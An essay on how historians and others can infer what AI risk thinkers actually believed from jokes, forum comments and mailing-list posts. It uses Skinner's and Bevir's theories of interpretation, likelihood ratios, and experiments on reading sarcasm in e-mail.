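# Reading informal online writing as evidence of what AI risk thinkers believed

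## What the sources are and what is asked of them

Much of the early argument about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe took place on mailing lists, blogs and internet forums, and much of the current argument takes place on social media. Informal online writing is thus a large part of the record of what AI risk thinkers believed and when. Here, informal online writing means list messages, blog posts, forum comments, chat logs and social media posts published without editorial review, and an AI risk thinker is anyone who has publicly written about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, whatever their conclusion. Historians, journalists, critics and lawyers quote this material as testimony, but its writers meant some of it as jokes or provocations, wrote some to see where an argument led, and wrote some in shorthand for a few hundred people who already knew the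 subject.

A few authors come up repeatedly. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 and argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced general readers to AI risk. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) and later founded the Alignment Research Center, usually gives lower odds of disaster than Yudkowsky. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable systems, so their old remarks about danger are now relevant to how they run those companies.

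### The venues and their readers

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a small organisation of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to escape the ordinary limits of human life. Burch (1998), a director of the institute, recalled in *META*, a notice to subscribers, that at first only members and paying subscribers could read the list, and that most of the people talking knew each other off-list. Around 1995 the institute dropped the fee and strangers joined. Burch's rules encouraged good-natured humour and forbade taunts. Mike C. (1997), in *Meta*, posted an earlier set of rules, told subscribers that the list was no place for "debating the basics", and warned that anyone who argued for dying a natural death at sixty would probably be refuted and then ignored. Members could therefore skip the premises that an outsider would most need. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*,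 described the regulars at their best as "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", and closed the message with a standing disclaimer: "Unless otherwise specified, I'm not telling you everything I think I know."

SL4 stands for Shock Level Four. Yudkowsky had ranked futuristic ideas by how much they unsettle people. In Nanotech Now's summary, level zero is present-day technology, level two includes interstellar travel and medical immortality, and level four is the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human minds take over the pace of change. The mailing list's first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, and about 200 people read the list in September 2002. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one. An entry in the web directory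 Curlie preserves the list's stated virtues for a post, "Intelligence, Fun, Importance, and Future Shock". A post needed only one of the four, so it could qualify just by being startling. The SL4 chat room had looser standards. Its hosts encouraged friendly chatter and warned visitors that a helpful stranger there might not know what the Singularity was.

Anyone could read the blogs, but their authors did not always write for the public. According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, the site began in November 2006 as a group blog on how to bring beliefs closer to reality, with a few dozen authors, though the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of it. Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson’s group blog on truth discovery* records why Hanson called the site a "forum" and not a "blog". To him, "forum" suggested that the authors were mainly talking to each other, with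 outsiders welcome to comment or listen, while "blog" suggested that they were mainly writing for other people. A post there may therefore be one side of an argument between colleagues. Comments were limited to 500 words. The personal blogs of Altman, Amodei and Christiano are closer to what Hanson meant by a blog, and some of their posts are long, careful essays that had no outside editor.

Much of the later writing on AI risk first appeared on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The site grew out of the Sequences, some 700 of his blog posts on how to reason. According to a short history on LessWrong, the site declined in 2015 and 2016, and a new team relaunched it in 2017. In a guide for new users, its lead moderator explains that regulars assume familiarity with the site's stock concepts, much as people at a mathematics conference assume calculus. Users applaud one another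 for saying "oops". They are willing to consider a weird conclusion if the argument for it seems valid, and they prefer to give something a 1% chance or lower where other people would call it extremely unlikely. The moderator adds that major news articles now link to the site fairly often, so many readers arrive without the background its writers assume.

The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Its readers include grantmakers and people choosing careers. In a guide in place until April 2022, the forum's moderators wrote that they would rather see an idea "presented imperfectly than not see it at all", and they urged authors to make concrete predictions even when highly uncertain. They also recommended an epistemic status, a label at the head of a post where the author states how confident or serious they are. They offered a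 separate format, Shortform, for "exploratory, draft-stage, rough, and off-the-cuff thoughts". The same author can publish both Shortform notes and polished research posts on the site.

A post on X, formerly Twitter, reaches the author's followers and then anyone they share it with, often without the conversation around it. Teasing, aphorisms and memes are ordinary there. Podcasts are speech, but their transcripts supply many much-quoted lines. Guests talk without a script for an hour or more, to listeners who may know nothing about the field. Hosts like to ask guests for their p(doom), slang for a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe, often without defining the catastrophe or the time span.

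### Writing, entertaining, endorsing, believing

Suppose a LessWrong user named Dana comments in 2016, "If the labs keep going like this, we're all paperclips by 2040." She is referring to a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people.

The archive has the sentence under Dana's account, which is usually enough to show that she wrote it, although people forge screenshots and many sites let authors edit old posts.

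She also entertained the idea, in that she thought of the outcome and found it worth mentioning, but that commits her to very little. In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, a running set of notes on LessWrong, Benito wished for a concise way to say that he is tracking a hypothesis to which he does not give even a 1–10% probability. His example is a householder who says that the plumber has fixed the leak, though he might be wrong. The householder has no particular reason to doubt the plumber. He keeps the possibility in mind because it would matter a lot if true, and because good evidence for it might turn up at any moment. A good deal of writing about AI catastrophe raises possibilities in this way, and English has no short phrase to mark it.

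Endorsement is a further step, which means putting a claim forward as one's own view rather than mentioning, exploring or mocking it. The same words would be an endorsement if Dana was answering someone who had asked in earnest what she expected, but not if she was explaining MIRI's position to a newcomer or parodying a gloomy friend.

Dana's credence is the probability she assigns to the claim. We can't infer much about it from her endorsement, since people assert things flatly at 60% and at 99%. Her sentence also begins with "if". Suppose she thinks the chance of everyone dying by 2040 is 30% if the labs carry on and 2% if they slow down, and that the two courses are equally likely. Her overall credence is then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16. A newspaper that reports her as believing that AI will wipe out humanity by 2040 makes her sound nearly certain when her credence is 16%, partly because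 it leaves out the "if" clause.

Someone who did not endorse the claim may still have held a high credence in it. People joke about things that frighten them, and Dana might have been joking while privately putting the odds at 90%. Proof that she was joking would mean that the comment is not evidence of endorsement, but it would leave our estimate of her credence about where other evidence had put it.

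### Five ways of going wrong

Dana's comment is open to five kinds of misreading, all of which turn up in real disputes about AI risk thinkers.

1. A reader misses irony or provocation. When a user of the EA Forum asked how long authors can go on editing a post, the first answer was "Depends on your AI timelines", ahead of the plain answer that there is no limit. ("Timelines" are a person's expectations about when very powerful AI will arrive.) Nobody on the forum would take that as a forecast. The joke does depend on many readers expecting such AI fairly soon, so it is some evidence about the community and next to none about whoever typed it.

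2. A reader takes a thought experiment for a view. If the thread opened by asking everyone to assume that no lab ever slows down, Dana was working out a consequence of somebody else's premise. On sites that prize following an argument to a strange conclusion, comments like this are routine, and the premise may sit several screens above the sentence that people later quote.

3. A reader takes jargon in its ordinary sense. Dana is not predicting anything about stationery. "Paperclips" is shorthand for any outcome in which an AI pursues a goal that leaves no room for human beings. Odd words at least warn the reader to look them up. "Update", which on LessWrong means changing one's probability in response to evidence, gives no such warning.

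4. A reader treats a loose number as a measurement. Dana may have got 2040 from a model of computing costs, or she may have wanted a round year that felt near. The house customs matter here, because LessWrong and the EA Forum both encourage people to attach figures to hunches. A percentage from a regular on either site is weaker evidence of careful estimation than the same percentage from someone who seldom gives one.

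5. Someone quotes the passage to a new audience. The usual name for what follows is context collapse, the meeting of audiences a writer would have addressed differently, so that words meant for one are judged by another. It can happen decades late. The post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* announced in 2026 that anyone could now browse the old Extropians messages through a convenient interface; some subscribers had first written to that list when it was private. Yudkowsky's 1999 announcement was for a smaller offshoot list, for people trying to bring the Singularity about, and he asked its members to treat any post not marked "public" as semi-confidential and not to quote from it. A historian who quotes such a post may have good reason to, but its author was writing for a readership that had agreed to keep it to themselves.

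The fifth error often leads to one of the others, since a new audience is least likely to catch the joke or know the jargon. Most of the errors credit an author with more belief than the text supports, but friendly readers tend to make the opposite mistake. Some of the embarrassing sentences in these archives were entirely sincere, even if it is convenient now to call them only thought experiments.

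### Who relies on these readings

How much an error matters depends on how the source is used. A historian tracing who first raised an idea mostly needs to show that somebody entertained it by a certain date, and a dated mailing list message does that well even if its author was half joking. The Extropians archive is a rich source for this purpose, because the list's members were already arguing in the 1990s about much of what is now called AI risk. It is harder to tell from the same messages what the Extropians believed.

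Judging someone's forecasting skill requires a credence, a date, and a claim definite enough to have turned out false. A funder choosing between AI safety and pandemic preparedness, or a graduate choosing a field, often cannot check the technical arguments and so must decide how far to trust the few people who made them. Old posts make up most of the available track record. Whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 99% could change what such a person does with their career, and a track record built from jokes and hypotheticals would mislead them into trusting the forecasters too much or too little.

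In political argument, a quotation usually has to show that the speaker endorsed what it says. Critics of the AI companies quote Altman or Amodei on the dangers of AI to show that they went ahead knowing the risk, and critics of the safety movement quote its members to show that they are fanatics. Neither side has much incentive to look up the rest of the thread.

A court may need to know what a person knew, intended or promised at a particular time. Lawyers first have to establish that the person wrote the words, which historians of these archives generally take for granted. A judge or jury with no experience of the forum may then have to decide how seriously a founder meant a ten-year-old blog post, with money or control of a company depending on the answer.

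## How historians infer belief from a text

Historians of political thought have argued since the 1960s about how to infer an author's beliefs from an old text. They had treatises and pamphlets in mind, but Dana's comment about paperclips raises the same difficulty, because we can understand the comment once someone has explained the jargon and still not know what she thought. The historian Quentin Skinner, in *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts*, starts from what an author was doing by publishing particular words at a particular moment. The political theorist Mark Bevir (1997), in *Mind and Method in the History of Ideas*, objects that an author's aims can change from one text to the next, whereas beliefs have to fit together, so a historian who wants to know the beliefs should read the texts side by side.

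### Meaning and force

Skinner, following the philosopher J. L. Austin, separates the meaning of a sentence from its force, which is what the speaker was doing in saying it. In Skinner's example, a policeman calls out to someone skating on a pond, "The ice over there is very thin." Anyone who speaks English knows what the sentence means, but to understand the episode we also need to know that the policeman was warning the skater. The warning may frighten the skater or only annoy him, but Austin distinguished such effects from its force. By the same reasoning, a post that frightened thousands of people was not necessarily a warning.

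Austin held that nobody has given a warning until an audience hears it and takes it as one. Skinner disagrees, arguing that to warn people is to point out that they are in danger, whether or not they understand this. If he is right, a joke that every reader took literally was still a joke. He also allows that circumstances can give someone's words the force of a warning that the speaker never intended. A newcomer who read Dana's comment as a warning could be right about how such words come across on that forum but wrong about what she was doing.

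The distinction matters most for irony. In 1702 Daniel Defoe published *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*, a pamphlet that called on the authorities to suppress Protestants outside the Church of England, and preferably to execute them. Its wording plainly means that religious dissent should be a capital offence, but Defoe was ridiculing the intolerance of anyone who would recommend this. A reader who misses the irony can understand every sentence and still get Defoe's opinion backwards, and studying the sentences harder won't help. Some literary theorists had argued that we need to know an author's intentions in such a case to avoid mistaking the meaning of the work. Skinner thinks the risk is instead that we mistake what Defoe was doing in writing it.

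Changing the force of a statement does not always change the belief behind it. Bevir (1999), in *The Logic of the History of Ideas*, imagines the policeman saying the same words to taunt a skater stuck in the middle of the lake. The policeman is now being cruel instead of helpful, but he still believes that the ice is thin. Bevir concludes that force consists only of a belief the words express and a motive for expressing it. Whether or not he is right, the two cases show that a historian of belief needs to find out how the speaker is using the claim. Someone who warns, taunts or concedes is normally relying on the claim being true. Someone who ridicules a claim is rejecting it, and someone arguing from another person's premise may have no view of it.

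### Finding the argument

To recover the force of a text, Skinner starts with the meaning of the words, which rules some possibilities out. The policeman can't have been asking a question, because his sentence isn't one. The historian then looks at what other people were saying on the same subject and asks how this text relates to it. To Skinner, any serious statement is "a move in an argument", for or against something that somebody had said or assumed. He borrows a comparison from the historian David Wootton, who likens reading only the one text to hearing only one side of a criminal trial. The listener can't see why counsel drops a promising line of argument, or spends so long on a point that looks trivial.

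Skinner's example is Machiavelli's claim that mercenary armies always undermine liberty. If political writers of the time often said so, Machiavelli was repeating or endorsing an accepted view, or perhaps only conceding it. If people had once believed it but no longer did, he was reminding them of it. If hardly anyone accepted it, he was contradicting his contemporaries, and may have been urging them to change course. The sentence is the same in each case, so we can only tell which he was doing by reading what other people wrote.

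A forum thread makes this easier in one respect, since it often preserves the other side of the argument. If the commenter before Dana had written that the labs would obviously slow down in time, her reply looks like a fairly serious denial. If that commenter had posted a mock obituary for the human race, she was probably joining in the joke. But the argument she was answering may not be in the thread. Skinner accepts the historian J. G. A. Pocock's point that writers sometimes respond to problems posed long before or in a different culture. Dana may have been answering a post from three years earlier, or a quarrel on another site that all the regulars had followed, and she would have had no reason to link to it.

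Sometimes there is no argument to find, as in a fragment among Nietzsche's manuscripts that reads "I have forgotten my umbrella". The philosopher Jacques Derrida used it to argue that we can never know for sure what a writer meant to do with his words. Skinner grants that this fragment can't be interpreted, because it has no context, and that every reading of an author's intentions is an inference that later evidence could overturn. But he denies that this uncertainty prevents us from knowing anything about intentions, since the same reasoning would leave us with no reason to think that life isn't a dream. A screenshot of a single post, without its thread or date, is about as little use as the umbrella fragment, but most posts in the archives come with more context.

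### From the text to the author

Suppose the historian has found the argument and the text fits neatly into it as an attack on some position. The philosopher Martin Hollis objected that this fit doesn't show that the author intended the attack. Dana's comment, for example, may work very well as a rebuke to the labs even if she didn't mean to rebuke anybody.

Skinner considers two answers. One is to stop caring about authors, and to describe what the text attacks or defends and leave it there. He has some sympathy with this, and it would suit a historian who was tracing how the idea of AI catastrophe spread. It is no use to anyone who wants to know what Dana believed. His other answer is to adopt the working hypothesis that whatever the author was doing, she was doing it on purpose, and then to test that hypothesis in three ways:

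1. Did the author hold the beliefs that someone would need in order to have that intention?
2. Did she have a motive? Skinner observes that every reader of detective stories knows how much a motive strengthens a suspicion.
3. Do her other attitudes fit? If she was recommending one course of action, we would expect to find her criticising the opposite course elsewhere.

These checks work less well on forum comments than on Machiavelli. The check on beliefs risks being circular, because to show that Dana was issuing a warning we would have to show that she believed there was a danger, which is what we are trying to find out. The check on motives helps little, because a person on a forum nearly always has a reason to want to be taken seriously and a reason to be funny. We therefore have to rely mostly on the comparison with her other attitudes, which assumes that a person's attitudes are consistent.

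### The presumption of coherence

In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), Skinner warned against assuming that a past author's thinking is consistent, because historians who expect to find a system tend to invent one. Bevir thinks this criticism confuses intentions with beliefs. A person can reasonably want to eat some chocolate because it tastes good and also want not to eat it because it is bad for her teeth, but she can't reasonably believe both that she is eating chocolate and that she isn't. The aims behind different texts can conflict in the same way as desires, but we hold beliefs to a stricter standard.

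Skinner and Bevir disagree, for example, about how to read Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* Hobbes argued that people should obey the sovereign out of self-interest, and in later works he wrote about religion. The scholar F. C. Hood tried to combine the two into a single theory, in which just people obey because God commands it and everyone else needs the argument from self-interest. Skinner replied that Hobbes meant *Leviathan* to rest on human nature alone, so the later texts are irrelevant. Bevir accepts that as an account of what Hobbes was trying to do in *Leviathan*. But if Hobbes also believed that God commands obedience, then he held both beliefs, and Hood was right to ask how Hobbes thought they were related, even though Hood's answer may have been wrong.

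Suppose that in the same month as her paperclips comment, Dana told another user that she was paying into a pension that would mature in 2055. A historian who looks only at aims need not reconcile the two remarks, because one belonged to an argument about AI companies and the other was advice about money. Bevir would have the historian ask how they fit together. Perhaps the paperclips comment was a joke. Or perhaps she put the overall chance of everyone dying by 2040 at 16%, as in the earlier calculation, in which case saving for old age makes sense. The apparent contradiction is useful because it gives the historian a reason to look for a credence that would explain both remarks.

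Bevir defends the presumption of coherence by arguing that we couldn't interpret anyone without it. To say that something is on the table is to deny that it isn't, so we couldn't attach a meaning to what people say unless we assumed that they generally believe it and not its opposite. He also argues that people need consistent beliefs in order to act. For example, someone couldn't book and pack for a skiing holiday while changing their mind at each step about whether there will be snow. But this second argument shows only that people are as consistent as their actions require, and writing a forum comment requires hardly any consistency.

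The presumption is a starting point. Bevir accepts that people reason badly, that their wishes interfere with their beliefs, and that historians sometimes make an author's beliefs look more coherent than they were. He says that in practice he and his opponents differ only in degree, and Skinner himself assumes in his third check that Machiavelli's beliefs were at least minimally coherent. The presumption also applies only to beliefs, and jokes don't have to be consistent with each other. If two of Dana's posts conflict, she may have been confused, or she may not have been serious in one of them, and we can't tell which from the conflict alone.

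Suppose Dana writes in 2021 that she has never expected AI to kill anyone. That could mean her 2016 comment was a joke, or that she changed her mind in between. Bevir points out that consistency between an earlier and a later statement is informative only if the person still held the earlier belief at the later date. We also presume that people keep their beliefs until they have a reason to drop them. Someone can go off chocolate for no reason, but someone who stops believing that chocolate harms the teeth must think the old belief was mistaken, and we expect something to have persuaded her. So the historian should look for whatever might have changed Dana's mind between 2016 and 2021, such as a new result or a long argument that she lost. If nothing turns up, the 2016 comment is a little more likely to have been a joke. Dana may also have misremembered in 2021 what she used to believe.

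Bevir also rejects the idea that a community's language settles what its members think. He attributes this view to Pocock, who explained some passages in Edmund Burke by the vocabulary of the common law and others by that of political economy, and who expressly declined to ask whether the two were consistent. Bevir replies that people who share a vocabulary use it to say different things, so the vocabulary can't fix their beliefs. The same is true on LessWrong, where optimists and pessimists both talk about paperclips and "updating". Dana's fluency in this vocabulary shows that she had spent time on the site, but it is little evidence of which side she was on.

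### The presumption of sincerity

In *The Logic of the History of Ideas*, Bevir argues that historians should assume people meant what they said unless there is evidence to the contrary. Deception only works because listeners generally expect people to mean what they say.

Bevir uses this against the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who held that philosophers hide their real opinions from the public to avoid persecution, so historians must read between the lines. Bevir objects that Strauss could only know this by studying some philosophers and catching them hiding things, which requires taking people at their word to begin with. Such evidence can justify what Bevir calls an expectation, something we learn about a particular group and might have to unlearn, but it can't justify starting from distrust. A critic who insists that every lab founder's talk of danger is marketing, whatever the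 founder says or does, makes the same mistake as Strauss.

However, the argument shows only that learning starts with trust, not how much trust a particular venue deserves once we know it. On SL4, being startling was enough to qualify a post, so a historian who has read a few hundred of its messages has reason to expect that some are provocations. That expectation can outweigh the initial presumption of trust.

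Sincerity is also different from literalness. Bevir defines a person's expressed beliefs as the ones they hope to convey, and deception as a difference between those and the beliefs they actually hold. Defoe hoped to convey that persecuting dissenters was monstrous, and he believed it, so by this definition he was sincere. If we presume that Dana was sincere, we presume that she wasn't trying to mislead her readers, but it doesn't follow that she was making a prediction.

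The main philosophical objection concerns how a historian could detect insincerity. Bevir holds that texts have no meaning in themselves, only meanings for particular people. In *Meaning and Intention* (2000), he gives the example of a couple, Paul and Susan, who are puzzling over a problem as they walk past a hostel staffed by women in what looks like Salvation Army uniform. Just as Susan suggests a solution, Paul says "hallelujah lass", a name for a woman in the Salvation Army. Susan doesn't know the term and thinks he is congratulating her. In *On Some Problems with Weak Intentionalism for Intellectual History* (2002), Vivienne Brown argues that Bevir's position fails when an author is insincere, because the historian then has to set aside the beliefs the author expressed and get the real ones from the work. That would mean the work expresses beliefs after all.

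Bevir (2002) argues in *How to be an Intentionalist* that a text on its own expresses nothing. The historian infers both what the author wanted to convey and what the author actually thought, and justifies each inference as the best explanation of the evidence. His example is a politician who privately blames the government for a recession but publicly blames a global downturn. Evidence that a person's stated and actual beliefs differ, he says, usually comes from their other texts and their actions. If he is right, people who claim to detect bad faith from the wording of a single post usually have too little evidence.

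The historian Alun Munslow made a more basic objection in his 2001 review of *The Logic of the History of Ideas*. He found it unconvincing to put rational individuals at the centre of historical explanation, because irrationality is an everyday part of how people think and argue. He added that people can say things without expressing any intention. Bevir replied only to the point about intentions, arguing that even an utterance nobody intended has a meaning only when somebody understands it in some way. The objection about irrationality applies to some extent to forum comments, which people often write quickly and sometimes angrily. Bevir's presumptions can still serve as starting points, since he never claimed that people are always rational, but they don't include a rule for how soon to abandon them.

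### Likelihood ratios

In *Uncertainty and the history of ideas*, Adrian Blau (2011) argues that historians can't be certain what past authors believed, so they should use evidence from different sources to weigh rival explanations, and then report how confident they are. He contrasts this with looking for evidence that fits a claim the historian already wants to make.

A simple way to apply this to a single post is to use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is if its author held the belief than if the author did not. Suppose 300 of a forum's 1,000 regular users believe that AI will probably kill everyone by 2040 if the labs carry on as they are. Before we read anything by Dana, who is a regular user, the chance that she holds this belief is 30%. She then posts a comment of a kind that 20% of the believers and 5% of everyone else will write at some point,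 so the likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 5 = 4. Since 60 believers and 35 non-believers will write such a comment, the chance that Dana is a believer is now 60 out of 95, or about 63%.

In a venue where provocation is common, the same 1,000 people would all be more inclined to write such a comment, say 40% of the believers and 25% of the rest. The ratio falls to 1.6. The comment would come from 120 believers and 175 non-believers, so the chance that its author is a believer is 120 out of 295, about 41%. The same comment therefore raises our estimate by 11 percentage points here, compared with 33 in the other venue.

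The general rule uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

For the first forum this gives (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 4 ≈ 1.71, and odds of 1.71 to 1 are again a probability of about 63%. The starting point matters as much as the ratio. If only 5% of the regulars held the belief, a ratio of 4 would bring the estimate to about 17%. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. The ratio can fall below 1 when a sentence is so extreme that only a parodist would be likely to write it.

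These numbers are invented, and a historian will rarely have good ones. The arithmetic is still useful because it makes us ask how often people who did not hold the belief would have written the same thing, and not just how well the sentence suits a believer. If Hollis's cap would fit half the forum, its fitting Dana is poor evidence that she was wearing it. Skinner's search for the surrounding argument helps us estimate how freely non-believers said such things in that setting, although we would need experiments to learn how well readers can tell when a stranger is joking. Dana's other posts, read with a presumption of coherence, help set the starting odds.

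One of Skinner's own readings looks weaker by this test. E. M. Forster ended *A Passage to India* with the name of the suburb where he finished it, Weybridge, and the year. Skinner suspects that Forster was mocking novelists who signed off more grandly, as James Joyce had with "Trieste-Zürich-Paris" at the end of *Ulysses*. He may have been, but signing off with a place and date was a common convention, and a novelist living in Weybridge with no satire in mind would have written the same thing.

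Repetition causes a different problem, because repeated remarks are often not independent evidence. Suppose Dana made the paperclips remark in three separate threads. A person whose line got a laugh the first time is likely to use it again whether or not she believes it. If the first post has a likelihood ratio of 4, then once we have seen it, the second and third may each be only 1.1 times as likely from a believer as from a non-believer. The combined ratio is then 4 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 4.84, which raises the estimate from 30% to about 67%, compared with 63% after the first post alone. Treating the three posts as independent would give a ratio of 64 and an estimate of about 96%, which is far too high. The same problem arises when twenty users repeat a forum's favourite slogan, or when ten articles quote the same comment. Three remarks are stronger evidence when they have less in common, for instance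 if Dana also said it in her own words to a worried relative, and again when turning down a job at one of the labs.

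## Experiments on how readers judge tone and sincerity

To estimate a likelihood ratio for Dana's comment, we need to know roughly how often readers mistake a joke for a sincere remark, or the reverse. Psychologists have measured this in experiments where they knew the intended tone, usually because they had asked the writer for it. Most of the readers were students who saw only a few sentences, with no thread or archive to consult, so we need to adjust the results before applying them to a historian reading a specialist forum twenty years later.

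### Sarcasm by e-mail

*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) compared how well people convey tone in writing with how well they think they do. In the first of its five experiments, students e-mailed a mixture of sarcastic and serious sentences to a partner, who judged which were sarcastic. The writers expected their partners to be right 97% of the time, but the actual figure was 84%. That is still a respectable score, since guessing would get 50%. Only a handful of pairs took part, so the size of the gap between expected and actual accuracy is very uncertain.

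The second experiment compared e-mail with voice in 30 pairs. Senders expected about 78% accuracy in either medium. Actual accuracy was 73% for listeners but only 56% for e-mail readers.

We can turn these scores into likelihood ratios if we assume that readers err equally often in both directions. A reader who is right 84% of the time will call 84% of sarcastic sentences sarcastic, and 16% of serious ones, so the verdict "sarcastic" has a likelihood ratio of 84 ÷ 16, or about 5. For a reader who is right 56% of the time, the ratio is 56 ÷ 44, or about 1.3. Suppose we start with a 30% chance that Dana was joking. If the first reader says she was, the chance rises to 69%, but if the second reader says so, it rises only to 35%. The two experiments produced these different scores with similar students and the same kind of task, so neither figure can safely be treated as a general error rate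 for written sarcasm.

In the third experiment, some students wrote to friends and others to strangers, and the friends were no better than the strangers at reading the tone. The last two experiments tested whether writers are overconfident because they "hear" their own sentences in the intended tone and forget that the reader can't. In one, Kruger and colleagues had some writers read their sentences aloud in the opposite tone before predicting how readers would take them, and these writers were less overconfident. In the other, students e-mailed jokes from a television comedy show. Students who had watched the jokes performed expected recipients to find them funnier than students who had only read them did, although the recipients got only the text.

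If an author says years later that a post was obviously a joke, they may be honestly reporting what they meant, but their claim is poor evidence that readers could tell. Even if hundreds of readers took the post seriously, that doesn't show the author is now lying.

Readers are overconfident too. *Overconfidence at the Keyboard* (2016), by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger, reports three experiments on emotion in e-mails and is the closest thing to a replication of the earlier work. In one of them, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, participants wrote an e-mail to convey a single emotion, such as disappointment with a new restaurant, and friends and strangers rated it for eight emotions. The readers were very confident, especially when the writer was a friend, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Riordan concluded that "readers can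 determine that we are angry, but cannot determine HOW angry". If this is also true of fear, a reader might correctly see that Dana was worried about AI but have little idea how worried she was, even though the degree of her worry is what bears on her credence.

The same account describes an experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues with 42 students. Each imagined sending a sarcastic message about a bad restaurant, "marvelous, just marvelous", to the person who had recommended it. Students who had first written about a time when they had power over others were more likely to assume that the recipient would see the sarcasm. This is weak evidence about the founders of forums and companies, because it is one small experiment and many studies that used a short writing task to put people in a frame of mind have failed to replicate.

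A historian can also be misled by knowing too much, a problem that none of these e-mail readers had. Deliens, Antoniou and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective-taking and frugal strategies*, gave 76 French-speaking students short stories about a woman called Anaïs, each ending with a voicemail she leaves for a friend. In one story, Anaïs goes to a dull dance class and then tells her friend Helen, who wasn't there, that the class is great. The student knows that Anaïs is being sarcastic, but Helen has no way to know. Students were slower and made more mistakes when judging whether the friend would hear sarcasm in stories like this than in stories where the friend knew the facts too. Similarly, a historian who has read Dana's private letters may see an irony in her public comment that no one on the forum could have seen. The historian may be right about what she meant, but would be wrong to use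 that irony to explain why the other users replied as they did.

The accuracy scores do not apply to the archives. A historian can read the rest of the thread, the replies and hundreds of other posts by the same person, which should help. But the students in these experiments shared a campus, a decade and slang with the writers, and the historian may share none of these. The writers were also trying to be understood, whereas someone posting a provocation may want to fool half the readers. Historians are probably overconfident too, since overconfidence doesn't seem to depend on how much the reader knows. If friends can't tell from how certain they feel whether they have read an e-mail correctly, a historian should not treat a strong impression of Dana's tone as evidence in itself.

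### Emoticons and other markers

Writers can make a joke easier to recognise by marking it. Thompson and Filik (2016), in *Sarcasm in written communication*, asked 51 people to imagine texting a friend and to make clear, without changing the words, whether a given reply such as "Great idea!" was sincere or sarcastic. Participants could add anything to the reply, and they used 72 different emoticons (faces and other symbols made from keyboard characters). The estimated chance of adding one was 88% for sarcastic replies and 51% for sincere ones. An emoticon of any kind is therefore only weak evidence of sarcasm, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 (88 ÷ 51). Winks and faces with the tongue out are better evidence, because participants rarely added them to sincere replies.

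How well a marker such as three trailing dots signals sarcasm can depend heavily on the sentence it is attached to. When the words were positive, as in "Great idea", participants added dots to 6% of sincere replies and 77% of sarcastic ones. When the words were negative, as in "Terrible idea", they added dots to 52% of sincere replies and 50% of sarcastic ones. Much of what people quote from AI risk thinkers is gloomy, so if trailing dots work the same way on a forum, they are almost no help in judging whether a prediction of doom was a joke.

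The absence of a marker is harder to interpret. In the experiment, a reply without an emoticon was about four times as likely to be sincere as sarcastic, but only because Thompson and Filik had told everyone to make their meaning clear, an instruction Dana never received. Deadpan humour depends on leaving the marker out, and Defoe would have spoiled his pamphlet by adding one. A historian can get a better guide than these ratios by collecting posts from the same forum whose tone is already known, perhaps because the author explained it in the next message, and counting how often the regulars marked their jokes.

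### Assigned essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested whether readers make enough allowance when they know a writer had a reason other than belief for taking a position. They gave 51 students at Duke University a 200-word exam answer about Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly by a student at another university. Some students read a defence of Castro and others a criticism. They also saw the exam question, which either let the writer pick a side or dictated one. The students then filled in a questionnaire as they thought the writer honestly would, and their answers gave a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for). A second experiment replaced the exam answer with the opening speech of a college debate.

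| Average estimate of the writer's attitude | Defence of Castro | Criticism of Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam, instructor chose the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate, writer chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate, team adviser chose the side | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

The gaps in the second and fourth rows would have been about zero if readers had ignored the assigned essays completely, but in both experiments the assignment only halved the gap. Readers had noticed the assignment. In the debate experiment, those who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the writer's freedom of choice at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris also had some students write their own assigned speech first, to remind them what it is like, but this made no consistent difference.

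The average rating of 44 doesn't show that readers took the assigned defenders for supporters of Castro. It is just above the arithmetic middle of the scale, and Jones and Harris warned that the scale had no true neutral point. The readers' own attitudes averaged 32, so they thought the writer was friendlier to Castro than they were, but not necessarily friendly. They also disagreed far more about this writer than about the others. Some discounted the essay almost entirely while others took it close to face value, a split the average doesn't show.

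A third experiment used recorded speeches for and against racial segregation. Actors played a Northern or a Southern student who had been given a list of ready-made arguments, so that a decent speech required no special knowledge. About half of the gap again remained when the speaker had no choice, 57% of it for the Northerner and 49% for the Southerner.

Readers also gave too little weight to writers' departures from their instructions. A debater who was told to attack Castro but gave a balanced speech has revealed quite a lot about their own views, since following the instruction would have been easier. Yet readers rated this debater as no more pro-Castro than one who had defended Castro as assigned. A historian might face a similar case in a post where someone explains a position on request, then adds an objection or rejects the last step of the argument. The author chose to include that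 disagreement, so it deserves more weight than the rest of the post.

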